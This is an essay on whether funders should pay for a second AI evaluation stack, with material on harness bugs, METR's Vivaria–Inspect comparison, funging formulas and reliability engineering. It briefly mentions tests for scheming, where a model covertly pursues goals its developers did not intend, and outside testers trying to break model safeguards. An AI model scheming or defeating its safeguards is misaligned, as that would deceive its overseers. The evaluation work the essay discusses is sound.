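# The value of deliberate redundancy in AI safety research infrastructure

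## What the infrastructure consists of and what can be duplicated

AI safety research studies whether AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work is testing how well models perform tasks such as breaking into a computer system or repairing software. Developers and governments use the results when they judge how dangerous a model is. These tests need shared infrastructure: the software that runs them, collections of tasks, closed environments in which a model can act without doing damage, programs that analyse the results, and organisations that maintain all of this.

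Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job, such as an airliner's two engines, so that one can check or replace another. Funders of AI safety research often avoid paying for it because a grant for a second version of an existing tool may only displace other funding or repeat finished work. But an error in a tool that everyone uses becomes an error in everyone's results. Which concern matters more depends partly on what the infrastructure consists of, since duplicating one part doesn't fix a fault in another.

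### From a task to a published number

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops the open-source testing framework *Inspect* with Meridian Labs. Inspect's documentation includes an example, in a few lines of code, of a capture-the-flag exercise, a cybersecurity test in which the player searches a computer system for a secret string of text, the flag. The example starts with a file of tasks, and each entry contains the instructions for the player, the files to place on the test machine and the correct flag.

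A harness is the software that runs a model on tasks, collects its outputs and computes scores. Two examples are Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness, which comes from the research group EleutherAI. According to EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs*, small details of implementation often govern a model's score, so nobody can expect results from one codebase to carry over to another. EleutherAI built its harness to run every model on the same inputs with the same code. This is a real argument for having one harness instead of several, because if each group writes its own, a gap between two models' scores may only reflect differences between the programs. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12*, the page for a 2026 version of the harness, lists hundreds of papers and dozens of organisations as users, including NVIDIA and Cohere.

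A language model on its own only produces text. To look for a flag, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can act as an agent. In the Inspect example, the scaffold runs a loop in which the model reasons about the problem, issues a command and reads the output, with a limit of three attempts at the answer and 30 messages. The choice of scaffold affects the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

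The model's commands run inside a sandbox, a closed computer environment where a model under test can act. Here the sandbox is a container made with Docker, a common tool for isolating programs from their host machine. The UK AI Security Institute built additional sandboxes because it found the existing ones too limited. For example, some could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to the internet or the file system.

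When the model submits an answer, a scorer judges it. For the flag, the scorer only checks whether the right string appears in the answer. Free-text answers are harder to score, so a second language model often grades them. According to Inspect's documentation, one of its standard graders has the model under test mark its own answers unless the user names a different model, a default that a careless user could miss.

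Analysis code then turns many such judgements into one published figure. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the version released in January 2026, METR assigned a human completion time to each of 228 tasks and estimated the 50% point from the model's successes and failures. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. Such estimates involve a lot of judgement. For example, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and it estimated the times for the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes on the earlier set of 170 tasks to 214 on the new one. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to random noise.

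An evaluation stack consists of the tasks, harness, scaffold, sandbox, scorer and analysis code needed to produce a test result about an AI model. A second stack is an evaluation stack, or a major part of one, that someone builds or runs separately from an existing stack with the same purpose.

Faults are much easier to notice in some layers than in others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, classified 16,560 user reports and requests from 57 harnesses. At the set-up stage, 36.2% concerned incompatible computing environments or outside software that had changed or gone down, problems that tend to cause visible failures. At the scoring stage, the most frequent cause, at 25.9%, was code that ran but gave incorrect results. Zhao and colleagues add that an infrastructure fault can look like a small shift in a score, and that only 22.8% of the harnesses can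 quantify the uncertainty around their scores. The rest give users no help in distinguishing such a fault from chance variation.

### Who runs the tests and who pays

AI developers test their own models. Government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test these models, as do nonprofits such as METR and Epoch AI.

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. One of its donors is the UK AI Security Institute, which also develops the harness that METR runs. METR therefore depends on the institute for both funding and software, and a review of the software alone would show only part of this dependence.

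Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and maintains difficult mathematics tests, has a different mix of funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* records two general grants in October 2026, one of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and one of $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Epoch AI also does contract work for companies whose models it evaluates, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and says it considers editorial independence when choosing partners.

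### Five kinds of duplication

People who say that a tool already has a duplicate may have quite different things in mind.

Running the same code again takes the least work of any form of duplication. Models vary from one run to the next, and Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time. Reruns show how much of a score is luck and can reveal an unstable test environment, but they cannot expose a bug in the code, because every run repeats it. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model whose apparent improvement largely disappeared once an engineer repaired the harness. Rerunning the unrepaired harness would have kept showing the improvement. A partial exception is when a frontier model fails every one of many trials. Anthropic advises suspecting a broken task in that case,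 but somebody still has to inspect the task to find the error.

A second team can write the same test from its description, without using the first team's code. If the two programs give different results, one of them contains an error or the description left something unspecified. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says replication by outsiders can reveal mistakes in the original implementation, unexpected sensitivity to small changes of prompt, biased scoring methods, and the effects of settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

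METR compared two harnesses in this way when it moved to Inspect from Vivaria, which it had developed in-house in 2023. It tested five models on the same tasks under both. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under Vivaria. o3's horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. METR suspects that these two models were sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. The other three models did not do significantly better under Vivaria. When METR ran three models on its newer tasks, their horizons were nearly the same under both harnesses. This is mildly reassuring about both harnesses, although one organisation ran all the tests.

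Both harnesses used the same tasks, so comparing them could not reveal faults in the tasks. A faulty scoring function, for example, would give the wrong result in both. In the same update, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a model could easily game the score, or the scoring function had errors.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether two implementations are separate. Inspect Evals is a library of ready-made tests for Inspect, now maintained by the London nonprofit Generality Labs. When the library's managers sought funding on Manifund, a website where individual grantmakers fund projects, a UK AI Security Institute staff member wrote in support that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, on the library's public code. A reader who didn't know this might well count a British and an American result on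 Cybench as two independent measurements.

Full replication takes a lot of resources. A back-check takes fewer because a separate evaluator repeats only a sample of the first evaluator's work. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors usually pick results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a decision threshold. That is a sensible use of limited resources, but estimating how often the first evaluator is wrong overall requires a random sample.

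Both teams may also implement a test perfectly and learn little, if the test is a poor measure of what they care about. Only another method can show this. The Forum's example is the capture-the-flag exercise, which may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack real systems. A tester who doubted it could set the model loose on a realistic simulated network, or have security experts read the records of what it did. Anthropic reports a related case from a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was handling a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy that led to a better outcome for the customer, but the test as written marked this as a failure. A faithful second implementation would have failed it too. When two different methods disagree, however, the result is harder to interpret, because either test could have a bug or the two could measure slightly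 different abilities.

A second provider is another organisation able to do the same work. It guards against faults in an institution rather than in its code, such as a reluctance to publish findings that a client would dislike. It can reveal such a fault only if it tests the same models and is free to report what it finds. A provider kept on standby can't do this, though it can take over if the first closes. If both providers run the same harness on the same tasks, a bug in the harness or the tasks affects both providers' results.

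A second funder provides continuity and some protection against dependence on a single payer. It doesn't find bugs, unless its enquiries before a grant happen to uncover one. Inspect Evals shows the need for a second funder. The UK AI Security Institute, METR, CAISI and the RAND research institute all used the library in 2025. Its managers, then at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, had one main source of project money, a contract with the Institute. They asked the Institute to raise their capacity from 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but budget limits and a new tax requirement reduced it to 1.2. The cut did not immediately make the code worse, but it left staff less time to answer bug reports. The managers sought $50,000 through Manifund to cover the gap, and individual grantmakers supplied it. Two of them, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, said that a larger funder ought to take over.

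### The funder's question

Funging occurs when one funder's grant leads another funder to give less to the same project and spend the money elsewhere. *The fungibility question*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares this to a wedding registry, where once one guest has bought the toaster, the next buys something else. The first funder has then in effect paid for whatever the second funds instead, and how much this lowers the value of the first grant has to be calculated. GiveWell treats funging and crowding out as the same thing, but crowding out also has a wider sense, useful here, in which new funding or a new project reduces what others would have given or built. For example, an engineer might drop plans for a harness because a well-funded rival has appeared, even if no grant has moved.

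A monoculture is the reliance of many users on one tool, method or provider, so that its faults affect them all. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables or misleads several supposedly separate components at once. For example, a wrong answer key would mislead two harnesses that share a task set, and the withdrawal of a funder would disable two providers that both depend on it. The number of tools is therefore a poor measure of protection, because three harnesses with a common weakness may be barely safer than one.

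Capture means that a provider comes to serve an owner, client or funder rather than the people who rely on it for independent results. A captured evaluator might still report accurate numbers but stop proposing tests that its client finds awkward, and checking its code would not reveal this.

A funder considering a second stack could instead spend the money on more runs on the existing stack, a recheck of its most important results, a new implementation, a rival institution, or a longer contract for its current maintainers. The choice depends on which fault the funder fears most, how likely the second stack is to share it, and how the money and people would otherwise be used.

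## The case against funding a second stack

A funder can think AI evaluations are very important and still decide not to fund a second stack, because another funder might pay for it anyway. Even if no one else would, a second stack would need engineers and model access that existing stacks could also use, and its results might not match theirs.

### Displaced money

The cost of funging can be put into a formula. Let f be the share of a donor's dollar that another funder offsets by giving the project less. If v is the good that a dollar does at the project, and n is the good it does in the other funder's next use, then:

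effect per dollar = (1 − f) × v + f × n

Suppose a second harness has v = 1.5, another funder's next use is worth n = 1.0, and f = 0.6. For each dollar donated, the harness gains 40 cents, worth 0.6, and the next use gains 60 cents, also worth 0.6, so the dollar achieves 1.2. A donor should therefore fund the harness if their best alternative is worth 1.1 but not if it is worth 1.3, even though the harness's face value of 1.5 is higher than both. With the same v and n, the harness beats the 1.3 alternative only if f is below 0.4, and the 1.1 alternative only if f is below 0.8. The alternatives need the same adjustment, because a figure of 1.3 that ignores funging may also be too high.

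Funging therefore reduces a grant's value only to the extent that the other funder's next use of the money is worse than the project. In *GiveWell*, a reply to the charity evaluator's reasoning about donors, Hoffman argued that people who don't assume they are unusually good at giving shouldn't worry much about crowding out others. In the formula, someone who trusts other funders' judgement should expect n to be close to v, in which case f hardly matters.

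The idea grew out of GiveWell's efforts to coordinate its donors with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell's December 2014 post *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns of the other's plan, that donor has a reason to give nothing, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell wanted such donors to be honest and split the gap.

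GiveWell faced a real case that year, when a donor privately planned to give $1 million to a deworming charity for which it had a $6.3 million target. If GiveWell counted the gift towards the target, the charity would end up with $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, the charity would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell raised the target to $6.8 million, which in effect set f at one half.

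A year later, GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three policies for a large funder. With "funging", the funder waits for small donors and fills whatever gap remains. This closes every gap, but it gives small donors a reason to stop giving, since their gifts only save the large funder money. With "matching", the funder adds a dollar for each dollar from other donors, which encourages them to give but lets them decide where the funder's money goes. With "splitting", the funder commits to a fair share and leaves the rest to others. GiveWell chose splitting and recommended that Good Ventures cover all of the most valuable gaps and about half of the other good ones. Good Ventures changed its approach again in 2016.

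So f depends on the other funder's rule. It is close to 1 under full funging, 0 under splitting, and negative under matching. Mixed rules give values in between. GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* includes a suggestion that Good Ventures first cover half of a gap, wait for other donors, and then fill half of what is left. Under that rule, each dollar from a small donor would reduce Good Ventures' final payment by 50 cents.

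This history bears on AI safety because the organisation that advised Good Ventures on these grants later became Coefficient Giving. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky said it did not want a reputation for fully closing the funding gap of every strong project it found. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) also gave a tentative estimate, which he expected to change, of the value of the "last dollar", the money a funder saves now and spends at the end. If the large funder is this unsure of its own n, an outside donor is unlikely to know it better. But if Coefficient Giving still leaves gaps open on purpose, a gap isn't evidence that a project is weak, and a donor who fills it may displace little other funding.

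In *Revisiting leverage* (2018), the charity evaluator GiveWell describes how it began to estimate explicitly both the chance that other funders would pay for a program and the value of what those funders would otherwise do with their money. GiveWell admits that these estimates involve more guesswork than most of its analysis. One useful check was to look at bednet distributions that a charity had considered but not funded, some of which other funders then paid for. An AI safety funder could similarly track whether the applications it rejected were funded by others.

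These guesses can change the result a lot. GiveWell puts the chance that another large funder would pay for a malaria prevention programme at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It values the leading alternative funder's next use of its money at about 14% of the programme's own value. With v = 1, the formula gives roughly 0.83 for Sokoto and 0.44 for Togo, so displacement alone makes Togo's value almost 50% lower than Sokoto's. GiveWell has many similar programmes to compare, while someone guessing who else would pay for a second harness has far fewer. The formula also takes v as given, and supporters of redundancy mostly dispute that figure.

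### When a new donor releases money

The same formula can favour a new donor. In a GiveWell example, a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 handing them out. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750. Here f is −1, because the other funder adds a dollar instead of withdrawing one. For the second harness, f = −1 gives 2 × 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.0, well above both the donor's alternatives.

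Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes how a new donor's gift can release money from an existing funder without a formal agreement. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures, still Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner. A grantee at its limit can't accept more from Good Ventures until somebody else gives. A dollar from a new donor can then release about a dollar from Good Ventures, which Coefficient Giving calls an implicit match.

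The size of the match depends on the limit. If a grantee takes at most half of its budget from one funder, each outside dollar lets that funder give one more dollar. If the limit is a third, the funder can give only 50 cents more. The match happens only if the large funder wants to give more than the limit allows and the grantee would stay smaller rather than relax the limit. Otherwise, the outside dollar brings in no extra money and may displace money as before.

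Coefficient Giving also claims that it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. It has an interest in making this claim, because it advises more than 20 donors in the field and invites people who could give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. It doesn't show the calculation behind the range. The range applies to grants it selects for outside donors, including some that Good Ventures has declined to make, such as grants to conservative groups working on AI policy, so a donor can't assume that a second harness would do as well.

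GiveWell warned in 2011 that the more leverage a donor seems to have over another funder, the more likely it is that the other funder has leverage over the donor. It suggested asking whether the other funder would have covered the whole cost without a match. If the grantee has a firm limit on how much it can take from one funder, the answer is no, however willing the funder is. Otherwise, the match may be money the grantee would have received anyway.

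Limits on the fungibility of money probably matter less for software than for policy work. Coefficient Giving argues that money is less fungible in policy because a group's funders affect its standing with the people it wants to persuade. A harness runs the same way whoever pays for it. An organisation that publishes judgements on companies' models is more like a policy group, because its readers have good reason to ask who funded it.

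When a large funder is slow, it also leaves gaps for others to fill. Coefficient Giving concedes that it was late to expand its grants for technical safety work, and it was glad that the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already active. The $50,000 that individual grantmakers gave to Inspect Evals seems to be a similar case. The library's main funder had just cut its capacity and no larger funder had stepped in, so f was probably low at the time. It would be higher if the $50,000 later allowed a larger funder to delay a grant.

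### Engineers and access to models

Even when the money is entirely new, spending it on a duplicate achieves less than funding the original did. Inspect Evals, for example, gave more than 90 tests in a standard form to researchers who would otherwise have had to use unmaintained code from separate projects. A second library couldn't provide that benefit again. It would mostly protect users against errors and outages in the first, and only when it didn't fail in the same way.

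A second harness would still need about as much upkeep as the first. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, supports over 20 model providers, and each of them can change its service. The institute's *Changelog* (2026) records that the version from 31 October 2026 fixed, among other things, a failure that occurred when an agent's tools changed while it was using a Claude model that Inspect didn't recognise. The developers of a second harness would have to keep up with the same new models and find similar faults in their own code.

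Even existing infrastructure can be short of engineers, as Inspect Evals was in 2025. Its managers calculated in an appeal on Manifund that year that they needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet their response targets more than 80% of the time, and they expected to have fewer than 45. Their new technical lead had been a research engineer at the UK AI Security Institute, and another engineer was dividing his time between the library and contract work for Anthropic. A rival library would probably want to hire the same people.

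This is weaker evidence of a shortage of engineers than it may seem, because the managers lacked money at that point and expected that $50,000 would let them reach about three full-time staff. But a donor who learned this would still have had a good reason to pay for the first library before considering a second.

In the same appeal, the managers report that users distrusted some of the library's tests and wasted effort running duplicate checks of their own. Paying the maintainers to check each test properly would save every user from repeating the work. But users would be wrong to stop checking altogether, since they'd then miss whatever the maintainers had missed.

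Access to models is harder to buy than engineering time. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, independent auditors typically have access only to the public version of a system and rarely see its code or training data. Some evaluators get access earlier. METR, for example, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. But a developer preparing a launch has limited time for outsiders, so a second evaluator may take some of the first one's time or have to wait for the public release, when its results can no longer affect the decision to launch.

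Evaluators can also lose access to models. When METR changed its tasks and software in January 2026, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A second stack built today could not rerun those models, so it could check the earlier results only by re-examining whatever records METR had kept.

### Comparable results and shared maintenance

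Some organisations have built a second stack and then given it up. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework. After a three-month trial, it replaced that framework with Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives avoiding duplicated effort as one reason, since every group that tests agents needs secure sandboxes and the groups could solve the problem jointly. Apollo had also found it painful to translate its tests into its partners' frameworks.

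Apollo Research expected that switching to Inspect would give it less control over the design and delay features it wanted. It also thought that moving old tests across might take weeks and introduce new bugs. It switched partly because Inspect's developers had answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and because it trusted them to maintain the software for at least a few years. The decision seems reasonable, but it makes Apollo Research dependent on one team.

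Shared software also lets each user benefit from what the others discover. An engineer at the UK AI Security Institute, writing in support of the appeal on Manifund, said that bug reports from Inspect Evals users had been very useful in developing Inspect. If half of those users had worked with another harness, each tool would have had fewer people looking for its faults. The benefit is greatest for crashes and other faults that users can see.

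METR moved to Inspect more gradually. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024) lists what Vivaria and Inspect could each do that the other couldn't. With Vivaria, a researcher could return an agent to an earlier point in a run, change its settings and continue. Inspect handled simple question-and-answer tests better and produced log files that anyone could open. METR was already considering whether to turn Vivaria into a tool for managing many copies of Inspect. Later, the tool's website, METR's *Vivaria*, carried a notice that METR was moving its internal work to Inspect, adding fewer new features to Vivaria and advising new projects to use Inspect.

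When METR published its first time horizons measured with Inspect in January 2026, it gave little explanation for the switch beyond describing Inspect as widely adopted and open-source. METR has stopped developing a separate harness but still builds the infrastructure it needs for its own operations. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR's Hawk platform runs Inspect tasks on Amazon's cloud and manages the credentials, logs and results.

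METR's comparison of the two harnesses gave these estimated time horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Earlier tasks, Vivaria | Earlier tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

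On the earlier tasks, only GPT-4o and o3 differed significantly between the harnesses. In a task-by-task comparison, METR found a significant difference on three tasks, about what chance might produce among so many comparisons. Scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, which METR thinks is probably due to the same two models. METR also examined the tasks with the largest gaps and found no systematic pattern.

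This is fairly good evidence for the sceptic. The two harnesses agreed closely enough that maintaining both would have done little to improve METR's time horizon estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was about a third higher under Inspect, but METR's test did not distinguish that gap from chance. METR did need a working Vivaria to make the comparison, but a single comparison at the time of a switch is much cheaper than maintaining two harnesses for years.

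Another argument for shared methods is that developers run the same benchmark in different ways. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* (Arnav, 2026), a LessWrong post, examined results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Benjamin Arnav, who had earlier written OpenAI's account of the benchmark's faults, found that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks with three tools, then switched to all 500 tasks with two. It later averaged over 5 trials for one model, 25 for another and 5 again for the next. OpenAI used 477 of the tasks, and Google averaged over 10 trials. Readers then compared these scores as though they came from the same test.

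Arnav wants third parties to use a standard method to run the tests that developers report when they release a model. A developer would hand over a nearly final model at least a week before launch, and the tester would commit to publishing the results. If the developer preferred its own tools, the tester could run the model with both setups and report both figures. The testers would ideally be nonprofits with several kinds of funder, none of them indispensable, and no AI company on the board. Until such bodies exist, he suggests that the companies agree on shared methods among themselves.

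His precedents are Euro NCAP, which has published standard crash-test ratings for cars since 1997, and American financial auditing, with its common accounting rules and an oversight board created in 2002. Carmakers attacked the crash tests as impossibly severe until a Volvo earned the top rating five months later. On behalf of nine countries and the European Union, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also calls for shared ways to understand advanced AI.

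These precedents support a common method more clearly than they support a single provider. Many accounting firms apply the same rules, and two evaluators could run the same protocol with separately written code. Arnav himself would prefer several organisations, but each would specialise in a field such as coding or biosecurity, so they wouldn't duplicate one another's work. His argument is strongest against a second stack whose builders choose their own tools and number of trials, because it would add another figure that seems comparable to the others but isn't.

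A common method still has to change over time. Euro NCAP marks ratings from different periods as incomparable, and Inspect Evals uses version numbers in a similar way. When a test changes enough to affect its scores, users who want a fair comparison must rerun older models on it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that this can be expensive, especially for tests of agents. With two stacks, somebody would have to pay for these reruns twice.

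*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose "harness" includes the scaffold, shows how badly results from different stacks can mislead. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another on a standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on that scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, a difference almost twice as large as the spread among the six models. This is one model and one pair of scaffolds, but a reader who compared scores from different stacks could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

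Zhang and colleagues nevertheless ask for disclosure rather than uniformity. They accept two methods. One is to use a fixed scaffold, but the resulting ranking holds only for that scaffold, which may suit some models better than others. The other is to run every model on several scaffolds and report how much of the variation comes from each source, which is impossible in a field that has kept only one scaffold.

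## The case for funding a second stack

Supporters can argue that a second stack may reveal errors in the first, limit how many results a single fault affects, and keep work going if a provider closes. Saltzer and Kaashoek's *Principles of Computer System Design* (2009) describes three matching steps in building reliable computers: detecting an error, containing its effects, and masking it (producing correct output despite it). A project can do one of these without the others. A provider on standby, for example, only keeps work going.

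### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The classic argument for duplication in organisations comes from Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration. His 1969 paper, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with the emergency landing of a plane with a faulty rudder. The pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau attributed this to the redundancy of airliners.

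Landau argued that an organisation can be more reliable than any of its parts, in reply to administrators, who tended to see overlapping agencies as waste (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022). He relied on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes, according to STLE's *The power of aircraft hydraulic redundancy systems*. If a part fails one time in ten and failures are independent, two copies both fail one time in a hundred, and three copies all fail one time in a thousand. Each added copy costs the same but makes total failure ten times less likely.

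Backups are especially useful in a long chain of steps. Acquisition Talk calculates that a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 36.6% of the time. An evaluation stack has fewer steps, but if each of its six layers is sound 95% of the time and any fault spoils the result, the whole stack is sound about 74% of the time. With a second, fully independent stack of the same quality, the chance that at least one is sound rises to 93%. Having two independent versions of every layer would raise it to 98.5%, because a sound scorer from one stack could then work with a sound sandbox from the other. The layers would have to be interchangeable, and in both cases somebody would have to work out which version to trust.

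Landau and Chisholm (1988) later applied the argument to NASA in *The arrogance of optimism*. During the Apollo programme, the agency developed alternative designs in parallel, ran independent checks and built backups for critical components. For the space shuttle, it cut parallel development and testing to control costs. Landau and Chisholm claim that this shift virtually guaranteed the loss of Challenger in 1986.

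That claim seems too strong. Apollo lost three astronauts to a fire in 1967 despite its many safeguards. More checking might not have prevented the Challenger disaster either, because engineers at the contractor Morton-Thiokol had already warned about the seals that failed and asked NASA to postpone the launch. Their warning never reached the official who made the final decision. A second AI evaluator would be of similarly little use if the people deciding on a release never saw its findings.

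Landau and Chisholm are more convincing on where to put redundancy. They recommend looking for the failures that could end an entire programme and adding backups there, as Boeing did when it gave the 747 three inertial navigation systems. They also accept that there is an optimal amount to spend on reliability. For an AI safety funder, this might mean first paying for a second scorer on a test that could stop a release, and only then for a second copy of a whole test library.

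### Revealing errors

Landau also thought duplication was necessary for learning. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes him describing any plan as an experiment once it begins, and recommending that competing strategies be run at the same time but separately. Without an alternative for comparison, nobody can tell which course is best. He added that an organisation with the fewest possible parts could not detect its errors.

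Suppose two independent stacks each give a wrong result 10% of the time. Only the first will be wrong in 9% of cases, only the second in another 9%, and both in 1%. Comparing them exposes at least nine-tenths of the first stack's errors. But when only one stack is wrong, it is equally likely to be either, and the disagreement doesn't show which.

Computer engineers often deal with this by adding a third copy and taking a majority vote. In an example from Saltzer and Kaashoek, a component that works 99.9% of the time becomes 99.9997% reliable in a group of three. If three stacks were each right 90% of the time, the majority would be right at least 97.2% of the time. But if two copies fail in the same way, the vote accepts their wrong answer and marks the working copy for repair.

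Evaluators may not need a third stack, because they can read a model's transcripts and inspect the code to find out why two results differ. A grant for a second stack should therefore include money for investigating disagreements. Saltzer and Kaashoek also warn against systems that mask errors without reporting them, since users then can't tell how much protection is left. Averaging two evaluators' scores would create this problem, so it's better to publish both scores.

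A second provider can also show that the first could have done better. Acquisition Talk reports that the US Defense Department was paying over $400 million on average for a rocket launch before SpaceX showed that a launch to low Earth orbit could cost less than $100 million. In AI testing, a second evaluator might get a model to complete tasks that it failed with the first evaluator. The first evaluator's estimate of what the model can do would then be too low, even if its code were correct.

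The errors a second stack can reveal depend on how closely it follows the first. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirmation and robustness assessments. In a confirmation assessment, outsiders check the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design, or examining the reasoning that links the results to a safety claim. In a robustness assessment, they test the model with their own methods or try to break its safeguards as an attacker would. The Forum cites METR's tests of autonomous AI research as an example of outsiders using their own methods, along with Apollo Research's tests of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

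Robustness assessments have the advantage of using a different method. A different method also saved the pilot in Landau's story, who steered with other parts of the plane. A second identical rudder might have had the same defect as the first. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous capability levels, while models near or past those levels may need both confirmation and robustness assessments.

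The two assessments also need different access. To repeat a developer's test, outsiders may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum says are often difficult to obtain. To run their own tests, they may need only a representative version of the model and existing documentation. A funder who can't secure the developer's cooperation may therefore get more from a stack with its own methods. The Forum represents the companies being tested, and its report leaves them to decide when to invite outsiders.

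The Forum describes a third service, supplementation, in which outside experts design tests for the developer's internal use. This may improve the developer's tests, but it doesn't provide an independent check on them.

Developers may also not look in the right places. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) argues that even good internal teams struggle to find every flaw in systems that about a billion people use in many languages. Doctors, lawyers, journalists and speakers of other languages can find problems that these teams don't know enough to notice. Longpre regards internal and external testing as complementary. Because this is an argument for wider coverage, it supports a second stack that tests new things more than one that repeats existing tests.

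A funder worried about an evaluator's accuracy can sometimes test it for less money than a second stack would cost. Someone could include a model with a known flaw among those the evaluator checks, without identifying it, and see whether the evaluator finds the flaw. This would measure how often the evaluator misses that type of flaw, which comparing two stacks cannot do if both miss it. But someone has to create the flawed model and keep it secure, and the evaluator might realise that it is a test.

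### Limiting how far a fault spreads

If ten groups use the same harness, a bug in its scoring code can affect all ten. If five of them use a second harness instead, the bug can affect only the other five.

A second stack doesn't necessarily reduce the number of wrong results. Suppose ten groups use harnesses that each have a 10% chance of a serious fault. If all ten share one harness, there's a 10% chance that all of them are wrong and a 90% chance that none are. If they split evenly between two independent harnesses, the chance that all ten are wrong falls to 1%, but there's an 18% chance that five are. On average, one group in ten is wrong either way.

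A second stack makes it much less likely that every group is wrong at once. This matters when a government or a developer treats agreement among several evaluators as strong evidence, because ten groups with the same bug will agree with one another. It matters less when each group's result feeds into a separate, minor decision. If only half the groups have the bug, their results will also conflict, which gives them a reason to look for it.

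A second stack is also more useful the sooner it runs. Saltzer and Kaashoek point out that the longer an error goes unnoticed, the further it can spread. A wrong score might first appear in a developer's report, then in a comparison of several models, and then in a decision about which safeguards to require. A second stack that runs within days can stop this early, but if it runs a year later, others may have a lot to correct.

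Other users also need to hear about the fault. Longpre says that people who find flaws in AI systems often keep quiet, email a single company or post on social media. He proposes a shared reporting system that would alert every affected developer, for example when the same trick defeats the safeguards of several companies' models. Evaluators could use something similar for faults in their tools. It would probably cost much less than a second harness, and a second harness would protect fewer people without it.

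### Keeping work going

Landau and Chisholm describe how Chrysler stopped keeping stocks of parts to save money. A strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, because those plants had no parts. An AI developer that relies on one outside evaluator could face a similar problem if the evaluator closed shortly before a launch.

A second evaluator helps here, but each one added extends coverage by less than the one before. Suppose evaluators survive for six years on average and are equally likely to close at any age. A formula from Saltzer and Kaashoek then gives an average of nine years before two independent evaluators have both closed, and eleven years before three have.

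Replacing failed components makes a much larger difference. Saltzer and Kaashoek calculate that data on three disks, each with an average life of five years, would survive for an average of 3,650 years if someone replaced every failed disk within ten hours. They warn against believing this figure, because disks from one manufacturer may share a defect and a single earthquake could destroy all three.

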